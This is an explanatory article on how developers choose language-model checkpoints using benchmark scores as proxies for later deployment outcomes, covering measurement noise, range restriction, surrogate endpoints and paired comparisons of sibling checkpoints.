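# Choosing AI model checkpoints by benchmark scores when the real goal is measured later

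## What is chosen, what is scored and what is wanted

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one point in training. Training a large language model takes days or weeks, and developers save checkpoints along the way, so a finished run can leave dozens of versions of the same model. Developers then choose one to release or train further, usually by comparing benchmark scores, which they can get within hours. But they want qualities such as reliable behavior for users, which they can observe only after choosing.

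### Where the checkpoints come from

Developers save checkpoints partly so that training can resume from the last copy if a machine fails. Training software often marks a second copy as well. *Checkpointing in NeMo Automodel*, a manual page for one of NVIDIA's training libraries, describes two automatic shortcuts. LATEST points to the most recent checkpoint. LOWEST_VAL points to the one with the lowest validation loss, meaning the smallest prediction error on data kept out of training, so a developer who uses it is already choosing a checkpoint by score.

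One training run can produce many checkpoints. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later training stages of OLMo 2, an open language model, and saved a checkpoint every 200 to 1,000 steps, depending on the stage. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model, 13 of them intermediate points of one reinforcement learning run. Sibling checkpoints are checkpoints from the same run, or variants trained from the same base model.

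Language models are trained in several stages, and developers choose a checkpoint at the end of each. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Everything after that is called post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or further training on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then writes its own answers, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely.

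In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe these choices for a family of open models. Before post-training, their 32-billion-parameter model went through a shorter training stage on higher-quality data. They ran that stage twice in parallel, merged the results and evaluated them to choose a checkpoint. In SFT, they tried several learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), picked candidates using a benchmark suite, and then asked each one a series of qualitative "vibe-test" questions. The SFT checkpoint they kept was a weighted average of two others.

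Most checkpoint selection is mechanical. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), for example, trained a model to play text-based household games in 15 supervised fine-tuning runs and saved 16 checkpoints from each. Each of the 240 checkpoints played 96 development games eight times. The checkpoint with the highest success rate in each run then played 134 other games as a test.

### One choice, from the scores to the report

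Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, trained a model to look at a picture and write a program that redraws it. They collected 1,095 pictures for evaluation and split them into two sets. They used the 150 pictures in the selection set to compare checkpoints and choose one. They used the other 945, the fresh test set, only to score the chosen checkpoint.

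Tian and colleagues scored the starting model and the checkpoints after 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 training iterations on the 150 pictures. The model had two attempts at each picture, the second after seeing the result of the first, and a fixed rule kept the better one. Judged on the kept attempts, checkpoint 100 had the highest share of programs that ran and produced a drawing (97.33%) and the best scores on four measures of visual similarity. They therefore chose checkpoint 100 before scoring anything on the 945 pictures.

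Their figures for the first attempt alone allow a comparison across both sets:

| Checkpoint | Programs that drew something, 150 pictures | Same measure, 945 pictures | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.00% | 83.07% | +1.07 |
| 100 (chosen) | 96.67% | 92.70% | −3.97 |
| 125 | 95.33% | 93.54% | −1.79 |

The chosen checkpoint's score fell furthest on the fresh set, and checkpoint 125 overtook it, but the scores are too close to show that the choice was wrong. Checkpoint 100, the chosen one, led checkpoint 125 by two drawings out of 150 on the selection set and trailed it by eight out of 945 on the fresh set. Two of the similarity measures on the fresh set favoured checkpoint 100 and two favoured checkpoint 125. Because the model samples its answers at random, the same starting weights scored 83.07% in one pass over the 945 drawings and 81.90% in another, which is a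 larger gap than the one between checkpoints 100 and 125 on that set.

The practice still works well. If Tian and colleagues had reported the single-attempt score on the 150 pictures, they would have overstated the checkpoint's performance on new pictures by about four points.

Even a score on the 945 pictures measures only how well the model redraws pictures of the same kind. Somebody who wants to edit a diagram for a paper cares whether the program is readable and easy to change. The target is the outcome the chooser cares about but can observe only after choosing. A proxy is a score that is available before the choice and stands in for the target. The proxy's predictive validity is how well it forecasts the target among the candidates at hand. A fresh test set does not improve predictive validity, because it applies the same proxy to new items.

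### Scores now, the outcome later

Developers choose a checkpoint soon after scoring it, but they measure the real goal later. In Olmo 3's SFT stage, Ettinger and colleagues spent 36 hours on training and about 12 on evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. The stages that built on that choice took roughly another week. After the first release, they continued their best RL run for 21 more days. A developer who releases a checkpoint to the public waits even longer, because evidence from use builds up over weeks or months.

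Waiting would not solve the problem either, because a developer can observe the target for all ten candidates only by releasing them all or putting them all through the next training stage. Usually the developer does this only with the chosen checkpoint, and so never learns how the others would have done.

Targets come in three main kinds, and they fail to show up in scores for different reasons.

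**Performance after further training.** A checkpoint from the middle of the process matters for what it becomes after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one partly pretrained model into six branches that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, between 0.1% and 1% of what came before. After identical SFT, all six scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and capability, which would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing among them. Yet identical further training then took them to very different endpoints. One remedy is to run the next stage before choosing. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of specialised training for the DeepSeek-V4 models, the developers judged continued-pretraining checkpoints by their value as starting points for SFT, and compared matched SFT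 runs with and without the extra pretraining. This allows the target to be measured earlier, but it requires extra training.

**Success in users' work.** *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the text a coding assistant has to read. Its developers compared the last five checkpoints of a run on 100 held-out segments. The final checkpoint agreed best with the teacher model it was trained to imitate, but it compressed worst and was the least likely to drop anything. The developers released step 2,000, the only checkpoint to pass all four tests on real workloads, although they note that a reader repeating their published comparison would pick step 2,200. The workload tests are also a proxy, since there were only four and they were run before release, but they are a closer one because they use the kind of traffic the model would handle.

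**Rare failures.** Some outcomes matter because they should almost never happen. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a rule the developers set in advance. A checkpoint was eligible only if it kept its translation and tool-use scores and gave clean answers to every probe about its identity and about crises. No checkpoint qualified. The developers waived one identity item, which the released model still fails. Their tests revealed that failure, but a test can easily miss a rarer one. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 500 prompts drawn from the same conversations has about a 95% chance of showing no instance. A developer comparing ten checkpoints this way would most likely see no harmful answers, or almost none, from any of them.

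### Why the top score may belong to the wrong checkpoint

**The score is noisy.** Measurement noise is the part of a score that would change if someone repeated the test with new items, new samples of the model's answers or new random seeds. Small selection sets produce a lot of it. *TrialJev* (2026), on a model that judges whether patients qualify for clinical trials, describes a selection set of only 15 patients. In one run, the loss moved between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint, while giving each outcome a 50% probability would produce a loss of 0.69. The paper calls the minimum a noisy choice.

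Single-checkpoint scores are much less reliable on some benchmarks than on others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares results from a single checkpoint with averages over several checkpoints of the same run. The apparent effect of the training method changed sign in five or six of 12 comparisons on BLiMP, a grammar test, but never on practical tasks. Some of that movement may come from real changes in the model between training steps, but a developer can't tell how much from one checkpoint's score.

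A noisy score can still pick the best checkpoint. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) selected checkpoints on 64 prompts, then estimated their quality from a far larger bank of answers to 64 other prompts. In 71 of 72 selections, the chosen checkpoint also had the highest estimated quality in the larger bank. These are also only estimates, but so much agreement is unlikely to be luck. Whether noise changes the choice depends on how large it is relative to the true gaps between candidates.

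**The score measures something else.** Even a perfectly precise score can rank checkpoints by the wrong quality. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares pretraining checkpoints by how they perform after further training on mathematics. After that training, the checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final one, even though more pretraining had improved performance on material resembling the training data. A developer who judged by performance on such material would have chosen a later checkpoint, and adding test items would only have made the developer more confident in that choice.

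**A score can track the target at one point in training but not at another.** The simplest case is a change in the scoring. In *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* (2026), the grading rubric changed from one training round to the next, so scores from early and late rounds were not comparable. The researchers made them comparable by rescoring every saved checkpoint with the final rubric, but that rubric may not track usefulness equally well for early and late checkpoints.

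The problem is harder when the model is also trained to raise the selection score. *PragReST* (2026), on a model for understanding implied meaning, uses a selection set that shares no items with its test benchmarks. That separation is sound, but the selection score is the training reward computed on new data. Tian and colleagues used several measures for selection, and one of them, a visual similarity score, was also the training reward. In such cases, training may raise the score in ways that do little for the target, and testing on new items of the same kind would not reveal this.

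### Two separate errors

A developer who picks the wrong checkpoint, when another candidate would have done better on the target, gives users a worse model than they could have had. Even when the pick is right, the developer can believe too high a score for it, because the top scorer tends to be worse than its measured score indicates (the winner's curse). The inflated score may lead the developer to release a model that should have been withheld.

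*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines checkpoint selection in models trained on mathematics. Choosing checkpoints by their generated answers worked better with more validation data, and it beat choosing by loss at the same budget. It remained unclear whether this method also beat keeping the last checkpoint. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on the same items used to choose it could overstate the gain.

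The overstatement from choosing and scoring a checkpoint on the same prompts is sometimes negligible. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested this by splitting 100 prompts at random into halves 200 times, choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. In each setting, the score on the half used only for scoring was within 0.003 of the reported score. This supports the reported scores, but it is not evidence that the chosen checkpoints were best for any purpose beyond those prompts.

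Readers often cannot judge either error from published results. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that most papers on RL with automatically checked answers don't specify their selection rule. In its own experiments, using each run's highest-scoring checkpoint instead of one at a fixed training budget added 1.98 points to the baseline methods and 1.71 to the new one. Some of that gain is real improvement from choosing well and some is luck, but readers can't tell how much is which from the peak score alone.

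### Ten hypothetical checkpoints

Suppose a developer has ten sibling checkpoints of an assistant and must release one. It scores each one on a benchmark of 500 items, with one attempt per item, marked right or wrong. The target is deployment success, meaning the share of users' tasks that the assistant completes in the months after release. The numbers in this example are invented, and the gaps between checkpoints are kept small because siblings share most of their training.

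| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 10 sibling checkpoints |
| Benchmark | 500 items |
| Typical benchmark accuracy | about 70% |
| Standard deviation of true benchmark accuracy across checkpoints | 1 percentage point |
| Standard deviation of deployment success across checkpoints | 1 percentage point |
| Correlation between true benchmark accuracy and deployment success | 0.5 |

True benchmark accuracy is the share of items a checkpoint would get right if it were tested on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind. The measured score on 500 items is that accuracy plus measurement noise. A correlation of 0.5 means that checkpoints with higher true accuracy tend to do better in deployment, with many exceptions. True accuracy and deployment performance each follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution across checkpoints. The developer chooses using ten measured scores, without knowing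 the true accuracies or the deployment results.

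## Testing whether a benchmark predicts the target

In the ten-checkpoint example, the correlation between true benchmark accuracy and deployment success is 0.5 by assumption. A real developer has to estimate this correlation, mainly from how earlier models did after release.

### From past releases to an estimate

The procedure has four steps.

1. Write the target down as a quantity that someone can measure on a fixed date. "Reliable behavior" is too vague. "The share of 2,000 randomly sampled user tasks that reviewers mark as completed, counted 90 days after release" would do.
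2. Collect past releases that have both a benchmark score and an outcome. Rerun the old checkpoints on the current version of the benchmark, and include releases that the developer later withdrew.
3. Estimate the relation, usually by fitting a straight line. The slope is the number of points of deployment success that go with one point of benchmark accuracy. The scatter around the line shows how far single releases stray from it.
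4. Fit the line again without one of the releases and predict that release's outcome. Repeat this for every release, and compare the errors with those of a crude rule, such as predicting the average outcome each time.

The third step can mislead because benchmark scores and user success both tend to rise from one release to the next. Almost any score that rises over the years will therefore correlate with success, and the release date might predict success just as well. A developer can check for this by comparing each release with the one before it, to see whether bigger jumps in score came with bigger jumps in success.

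In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) want to apply this principle to leaderboards for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They define predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks used for scoring and their ranks on other tasks. This correlation describes the whole ranking rather than any single agent, so they also propose a composite score for each agent. The score is the agent's average result minus penalties for an unstable rank and for uneven results across tasks. They have not yet settled the weights.

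Patel and colleagues propose three tests, all on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The mildest holds back a random share of the tasks. A harder one ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and checks the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords the tasks, renames the machines, shifts the dates and adds irrelevant details. They also set out predictions in advance that, if wrong, would refute their argument. For example, they expect rank correlations below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests, and they expect one of the top three agents to fall out of the top five in at least 10% of random splits.

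Patel and colleagues have specified this experiment but not yet run it, and they have no data linking any ranking to outcomes in real plants, such as how often operators override the agent. Even a good result on all three tests would show only that the ranking carries over to other parts of the same benchmark.

### Predicting a model left out of the fit

The fourth step matters most when a developer has many possible proxies and few models, because some combination of proxies will then match past results by luck. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) show in *PACE* how large this effect can be. They wanted to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, which can cost thousands of dollars per model, from questions that need a single answer. They had 14 models and tens of thousands of these questions from 19 cheap benchmarks.

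Their method, PACE, picks 100 questions, favouring those on which the models' results correlate with their agent scores and those that capture the main differences among models across the whole pool. A regression then predicts a model's agent score from its results on these questions. Song and colleagues left out each model in turn, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the agent score of the model left out. They compared PACE with Lasso, a standard method that selects predictors while fitting them. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, which compares only the order of the models.

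| Agent benchmark | PACE, models in the fit | PACE, model left out | Lasso, models in the fit | Lasso, model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with screenshots) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

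On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso ranked all 14 models correctly when it was fitted to their scores, but did little better than chance on a model left out of the fit. PACE was also less accurate on left-out models, but on average it still picked the better of two models 84% of the time. Getting equally good predictions from a random sample of the agent tasks would cost roughly 100 times as much.

A proxy can predict every score nearly right and still put the models in the wrong order if their scores are close together. Lasso's predictions for SWE-bench Verified were off by only 2.8 percentage points on average, against 2.1 for PACE, which suggests that the models scored close together. Somebody choosing a checkpoint needs the order, so they should judge a proxy by how well it ranks the held-out models.

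Leaving out one model at a time is also a fairly easy test here because the 14 models include close relatives, such as Kimi K2 and K2.5. When Song and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed in the fit. Leaving out whole families would better match the situation of a developer with a new kind of model. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike the ones in the fit.

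PACE chose 100 questions to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, and 63 of them came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web page screenshots, even though fixing the bugs in SWE-bench Verified requires only text. The set has very little construct validity as a test of bug fixing, where construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It still predicts the scores, probably because the visual questions separate strong models from weak ones, and strong models also tend to be better at fixing bugs.

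That is good enough for comparing models from different developers, but it may not be for checkpoints from one run, which differ much less in overall strength. Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor training checkpoints, but they tested it only on 14 separately released models.

### Why a correlation shrinks among siblings

Past releases usually span a wider range of ability than sibling checkpoints, so a benchmark that ranks the releases well can still rank the siblings badly. Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and a short formula gives its size.

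Let r be the correlation between benchmark score and deployment success across many models. Let u be the spread of the siblings' scores divided by the spread across all the models, with both spreads measured as standard deviations. The correlation among the siblings is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula follows from fitting a line to outcomes against scores, with both measured in units of their standard deviation across all models. The line has slope r, and the part of the outcome that the score doesn't explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Among siblings, the scores have a standard deviation of only u, so they account for a standard deviation of ru in the outcome, while the unexplained part varies as much as before. The formula divides ru by the total standard deviation of the outcome among siblings.

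With r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, the scores account for a spread of 0.18 and the unexplained part has a spread of 0.44. The combined spread is about 0.47, so the correlation among siblings is about 0.38. The last column below gives the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates also does better in deployment, if scores and deployment performance both follow a bell-shaped distribution.

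| Siblings' spread as a share of the full spread (u) | Correlation among siblings, if it is 0.9 across all models | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 56% |

The ten hypothetical checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point in true accuracy. If the developer's past releases had a standard deviation of 5 points, u would be 0.2, and a correlation of 0.5 among the checkpoints would correspond to about 0.94 across the releases. Few real benchmarks are likely to correlate that strongly with the target, so the example likely assumes a better benchmark than most.

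The formula holds only if the slope and the unexplained scatter are the same among siblings as across all models. The scatter may well be smaller among siblings, because they share an architecture and most of their training data and because the developer would put any of them into the same product. If the scatter were half as large, the correlation in the case above would be 0.64 instead of 0.38.

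The slope relating benchmark scores to the target across releases is harder to trust when comparing checkpoints from the same run. Across releases, higher scores often come from larger models and better data, which also help users. Within one run, a higher score may come from a late batch of training data that resembles the benchmark, which may not help users at all. The slope within a run could then be zero or negative, even if it is positive across releases.

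*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case in which a narrow range probably matters. It uses published results for about a dozen models to compare the scores of base models (models before post-training) on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with the scores of their post-trained versions on agent tasks. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Most correlations between the general and agent benchmarks were weak, and most were negative.

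Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. That range is too narrow for much of a correlation to appear, so the results do not show that general knowledge is useless to an agent. A narrow range shrinks a correlation but does not reverse it, so the negative signs need another explanation. They may be due to chance, since there were so few models, or to differences in post-training, which took place between the two measurements. These tests still give a developer little help in choosing among strong models.

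Qin and colleagues' own benchmark, APTBench, is a better predictor. It turns records of successful agent work into questions that a base model can answer, for instance by showing the first steps of a bug fix and asking for the best next step. Its scores correlated strongly and positively with the post-trained models' results on SWE-bench Verified.

The comparison with the general tests is not quite fair, however, because Qin and colleagues had to drop several models whose base versions were not public. Also, 1,575 of the 3,727 software questions in the proxy use bugs from SWE-bench Lite, which comes from the same larger collection as the target, SWE-bench Verified. The correlation also rose when they removed the tasks with very long inputs, including one on which GLM-4.5 had scored zero. Removing those tasks may be justified, but a developer who tries several versions of a proxy and keeps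 the one that fits best needs to test it on new models.

### How little a few releases prove

Suppose a developer has eight past releases and finds a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark score and deployment success. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.96, so the benchmark could be anything from a very weak predictor to a nearly perfect one.

Applying the range restriction formula brings the lower end of the interval close to zero. With u = 0.2, a correlation of 0.22 across releases becomes 0.04 among siblings, and one of 0.96 becomes 0.58. Thirty releases with the same correlation would narrow the interval across releases to between 0.62 and 0.90, but few developers have thirty releases with comparable outcomes.

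Published evidence is also limited by small samples. Patel and colleagues cite a competition on their maintenance benchmark that drew 149 teams, but far fewer had results on both the public leaderboard and the hidden evaluation. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams for planning tasks. For execution tasks, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45.

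The planning result shows that the public ranking had some predictive value. The other result is compatible with anything from a moderate positive relation to a strong negative one, and Patel and colleagues call it only suggestive. Both figures are below their threshold of 0.85, but measurement noise alone could explain this. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores among them, too few to rank them reliably even on tasks of the same kind.

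In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) study agent harnesses, the software around a model that supplies plans, connects tools and checks results. They asked whether extra tests of a model would help predict if it completes a task, using 1,547 simulated customer service runs but only six models. Their baseline prediction used the model's score on a short benchmark and three measures of task complexity. They fitted it on five models, used it to predict the sixth model's results, and repeated this until each model had been left out once.

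| Information used | Share of variation explained in the left-out model's runs (R²) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score and task complexity | 0.152 |
| The same, plus separate tests of planning, tool coordination and noticing failures | 0.154 |
| The same, plus measures of those skills taken from the models' own runs | 0.083 |

The separate tests, which Zhang and colleagues call held-out probes, added 0.002. Measures taken from the models' runs made the predictions worse, much as Lasso's extra predictors did with 14 models.

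Such tests could still work. Zhang and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals, and a modest benefit would be hard to detect with only six models. Their tool coordination test was also unreliable, because the model rankings from its two halves matched poorly even after they added harder items. But the result does show that a test designed to measure a skill the task obviously needs may add nothing to a plain benchmark score.

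Their figures also show how much a single model can change the correlation. Claude Haiku answered everything correctly on the short benchmark, the best score of the six, but its success rate in customer service without extra support was zero. Including it lowers the correlation between benchmark score and success from about 0.97 across the other five models to about 0.48. That zero is uncertain, since one of the study's main comparisons has only ten matched runs for that model, but a developer with six past releases could easily have a similar outlier.

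### Outcomes exist only for released checkpoints

The outcomes come from past releases, which are not a random sample of checkpoints. How this distorts the estimate depends on why the developer released those checkpoints.

If the developer released every checkpoint with a high enough benchmark score, the released checkpoints span a narrow range of scores, which shrinks the correlation as the formula predicts. But the slope of the fitted line stays about right, because the developer used only the score to decide.

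Most developers use other information as well. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, put qualitative questions to the Olmo 3 candidates after scoring them. A low scorer then gets released only if it impressed the people who tried it. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of four kinds of checkpoint and releases everything except the kind that fails on both counts:

| Benchmark score | Testers' impression | Deployment success | Released |
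|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 66% | Yes |
| High | Poor | 62% | Yes |
| Low | Good | 64% | Yes |
| Low | Poor | 60% | No |

Across all four kinds of checkpoint, high scorers average 64% and low scorers 62%. Among the released checkpoints, both groups average 64%. The developer would conclude that the benchmark has no value and might drop it, although it works as well as before. With a stricter release rule, a useful benchmark can even appear harmful.

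One remedy is a shadow run, in which the developer sends copies of real user requests to an unreleased checkpoint without showing users its answers. Reviewers grade these answers the same way they grade the released checkpoint's. This gives results for sibling checkpoints that would otherwise have none, including those with low benchmark scores. A shadow run works best for requests that need a single answer. In a long conversation, the user's second message responds to what the released checkpoint said, so the copied messages soon stop making sense as replies to the unreleased one. Reviewers may also approve answers that would not have helped the user.

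Another remedy is to choose at random among checkpoints that are nearly tied on the benchmark, and to record each one's probability of being chosen. The testers' impressions then no longer decide which one is released, and over many releases the developer can learn how well those impressions predict the target. The developer gives up little by choosing at random, because the benchmark gave little reason to prefer one of the tied checkpoints.

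Developers learn almost nothing about how well a benchmark predicts the target by choosing randomly among near-ties, because the tied checkpoints have nearly the same score. To learn how well score differences predict outcomes among sibling checkpoints, the developer needs outcomes for siblings whose scores differ clearly. These can come from shadow runs, which pose no risk to users, or from live tests on a small share of traffic, which pose some risk.

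### Surrogate endpoints in medicine and online experiments

None of the four studies above has outcomes from real deployment. PACE and APTBench predict other benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues predict success in simulated customer service, and Patel and colleagues have yet to run their experiment. Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate endpoint, and they have much more experience checking such early measurements against the outcome that matters.

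The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a famous case of a surrogate measure failing to predict the target. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The trial compared such drugs with a placebo and found that two of them suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

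Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already set a criterion that rules out such cases. The surrogate must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome. The heart drugs failed this condition because they also harmed patients in a way the count of irregular beats did not reflect.

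For checkpoints, the criterion requires that answers with the same proxy result help users equally often, whichever checkpoint produced them. Suppose a developer compares an old and a new checkpoint of a coding assistant. The proxy is whether the code passes automated tests, and the target is whether the user's task succeeds.

| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass the tests | 60% | 70% |
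| User success when the tests pass | 90% | 80% |
| User success when the tests fail | 40% | 30% |
| User success overall | 70% | 65% |

For both checkpoints, code that passes the tests is far more likely to help the user than code that fails. The new checkpoint passes more often, but its users succeed less often. *Criteria for Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox. It could happen if training taught the new checkpoint to write code that passes the tests but handles unusual inputs poorly. A developer who applied the old checkpoint's success rates to the new one's test results would predict a 75% success rate and be wrong by ten points.

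The developer needs to know whether a checkpoint that raises the proxy also raises the target. As the example shows, a strong correlation across one checkpoint's answers, or across users, does not show this.

Using several early measurements makes it more likely that one of them will detect the harm. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes how to combine them. An analyst fits a model that predicts the final outcome from the early measurements, using older data that contain both. In a new experiment, where only the early measurements exist so far, the analyst uses the model to predict each person's outcome and compares the average predictions for the two groups.

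"The Surrogate Index" tests its method on a job training programme in California. Using employment figures from the first year and a half, the index could have estimated the programme's average effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of a direct estimate from the nine-year data.

The method requires two things beyond a fair comparison between the groups. First, the early measurements together must capture the whole effect on the outcome, which is Prentice's criterion for a set of surrogates. A developer could build an index from test results, the share of answers that users rewrite and the share of users who return within a week. In the coding example, the share of rewritten answers might reveal the problem that the tests missed. Second, the relation between the measurements and the outcome must be the same in the old data and the new experiment.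 This condition is the riskier one for language models, because each round of training can change how passing a test relates to the outcome for users.

In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) use finished experiments on an online recommendation system. Each experiment is one data point, recording how much a change to the system moved the early metrics and how much it moved the long-term outcome. They first estimate how much of the measured movement is noise, then weight the early metrics so that their combination best tracks the long-term effect.

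The best combination of metrics depends on the size of the next experiment. In a small experiment, a steady metric that tracks the outcome loosely can be more useful than a noisy one that tracks it closely. With more users, the noise shrinks and the metric that tracks the outcome closely becomes more useful. A developer choosing a benchmark faces the same trade-off, since the best proxy with 100 test items may not be the best with 5,000.

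For checkpoint selection, the equivalent of one such experiment is a comparison of two sibling checkpoints serving similar users at the same time. A developer with eight past releases may have eight outcomes but no comparisons of this kind. Randomly splitting users between two siblings at each release would add one comparison each time and directly measure how benchmark scores relate to the target among siblings.

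## Measuring the difference between two checkpoints

Sibling checkpoints are hard to tell apart even on a benchmark that predicts the target well. In the ten-checkpoint example, two checkpoints picked at random differ in true accuracy by only about 1.1 points on average, and noise in the scores can easily hide a gap that small. The noise comes from the finite set of items, random sampling of answers, fluctuation during training, random seeds and the test set-up, so adding items reduces only some of it.

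### The finite set of items

A benchmark is a sample of the questions a developer could have asked, and a checkpoint may score well because the sample happens to suit it. The standard error gives the typical size of this luck. For items marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of items. A checkpoint that scores 70% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 66% to 74%.

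The formula assumes the questions are independent. If a benchmark has five questions on each of 100 passages, a checkpoint that misreads a passage may get all five wrong, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. A simple fix is to average the five results for each passage and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

More items reduce the standard error, but only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many.

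### Comparing answers item by item

If two checkpoints each answered a different set of 500 items, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.05² + 2.05²), or 2.90 points. Siblings usually answer the same items, so an easy set raises both scores. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.75, which is plausible because they share most of their training. The standard error of the difference is then

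√(2 × 2.05² × (1 − 0.75)) = 1.45 points

Each score keeps about 1 point of noise of its own (2.05 × √0.25), and the rest cancels in the subtraction.

The developer doesn't need to know the correlation, because the item results already reflect it. Suppose checkpoints A and B answer the 500 items as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 325 | 31 |
| A wrong | 21 | 123 |

A scores 71.2% and B scores 69.2%. The developer gives each of the 500 items +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. These values average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.322. Dividing the standard deviation by √500 gives a standard error of 1.44 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points. A may well be better, but the developer can't conclude that from this test because the interval includes zero. Without pairing, the interval would run from −3.7 to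 7.7 points.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller notes that pairing reduces variance without new data. He recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation when comparing models.

The table shows what would change in the example with 2,000 items. The last two rows apply to two checkpoints picked at random from the ten.

| | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
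| Standard error of one score | 2.05 points | 1.02 points |
| Standard error of the difference, different items | 2.90 points | 1.45 points |
| Standard error of the difference, same items | 1.45 points | 0.72 points |
| Chance that the higher scorer has the higher true accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Chance that the higher scorer does better in deployment | 61% | 65% |

Testing both checkpoints on the same 500 items is as precise as testing each on a different set of 2,000. But even a perfect measurement of accuracy would raise the last figure to only 67%, because the correlation between true accuracy and deployment success is 0.5. A developer who already has 2,000 items would gain more from a better proxy than from adding items.

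Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to many models by fitting one statistical model to all their answers. With only two models, its test agrees with the paired interval. Testing all ten together protects against these false alarms, but the top checkpoint's score is still biased upwards because the developer picked it for being the highest.

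### Random sampling of answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same checkpoint can get an item right in one run and wrong in the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, and calls the luck in which items the test contains data noise. If pᵢ is the chance of a right answer on item i, the two add up as follows:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

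The first term on the right is prediction noise and the second is data noise. With one attempt per item, the standard error of 2.05 points already includes both. A developer can estimate prediction noise by running the same test several times, but repeated runs don't measure how the checkpoint would do on other items.

Averaging several attempts per item reduces prediction noise, but how much this helps when comparing siblings depends on why they disagree. In the example, they disagree on about 10% of items. If they have nearly the same chance of success on every item and disagree only through random sampling, four attempts per item would cut the standard error of the difference from 1.45 to 0.72 points, as would using 2,000 items. If each checkpoint always gives the same answer to the same item, extra attempts don't reduce the standard error. Most siblings probably fall in between. New items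 help in both cases, but they usually cost more than extra attempts because somebody has to write and check them.

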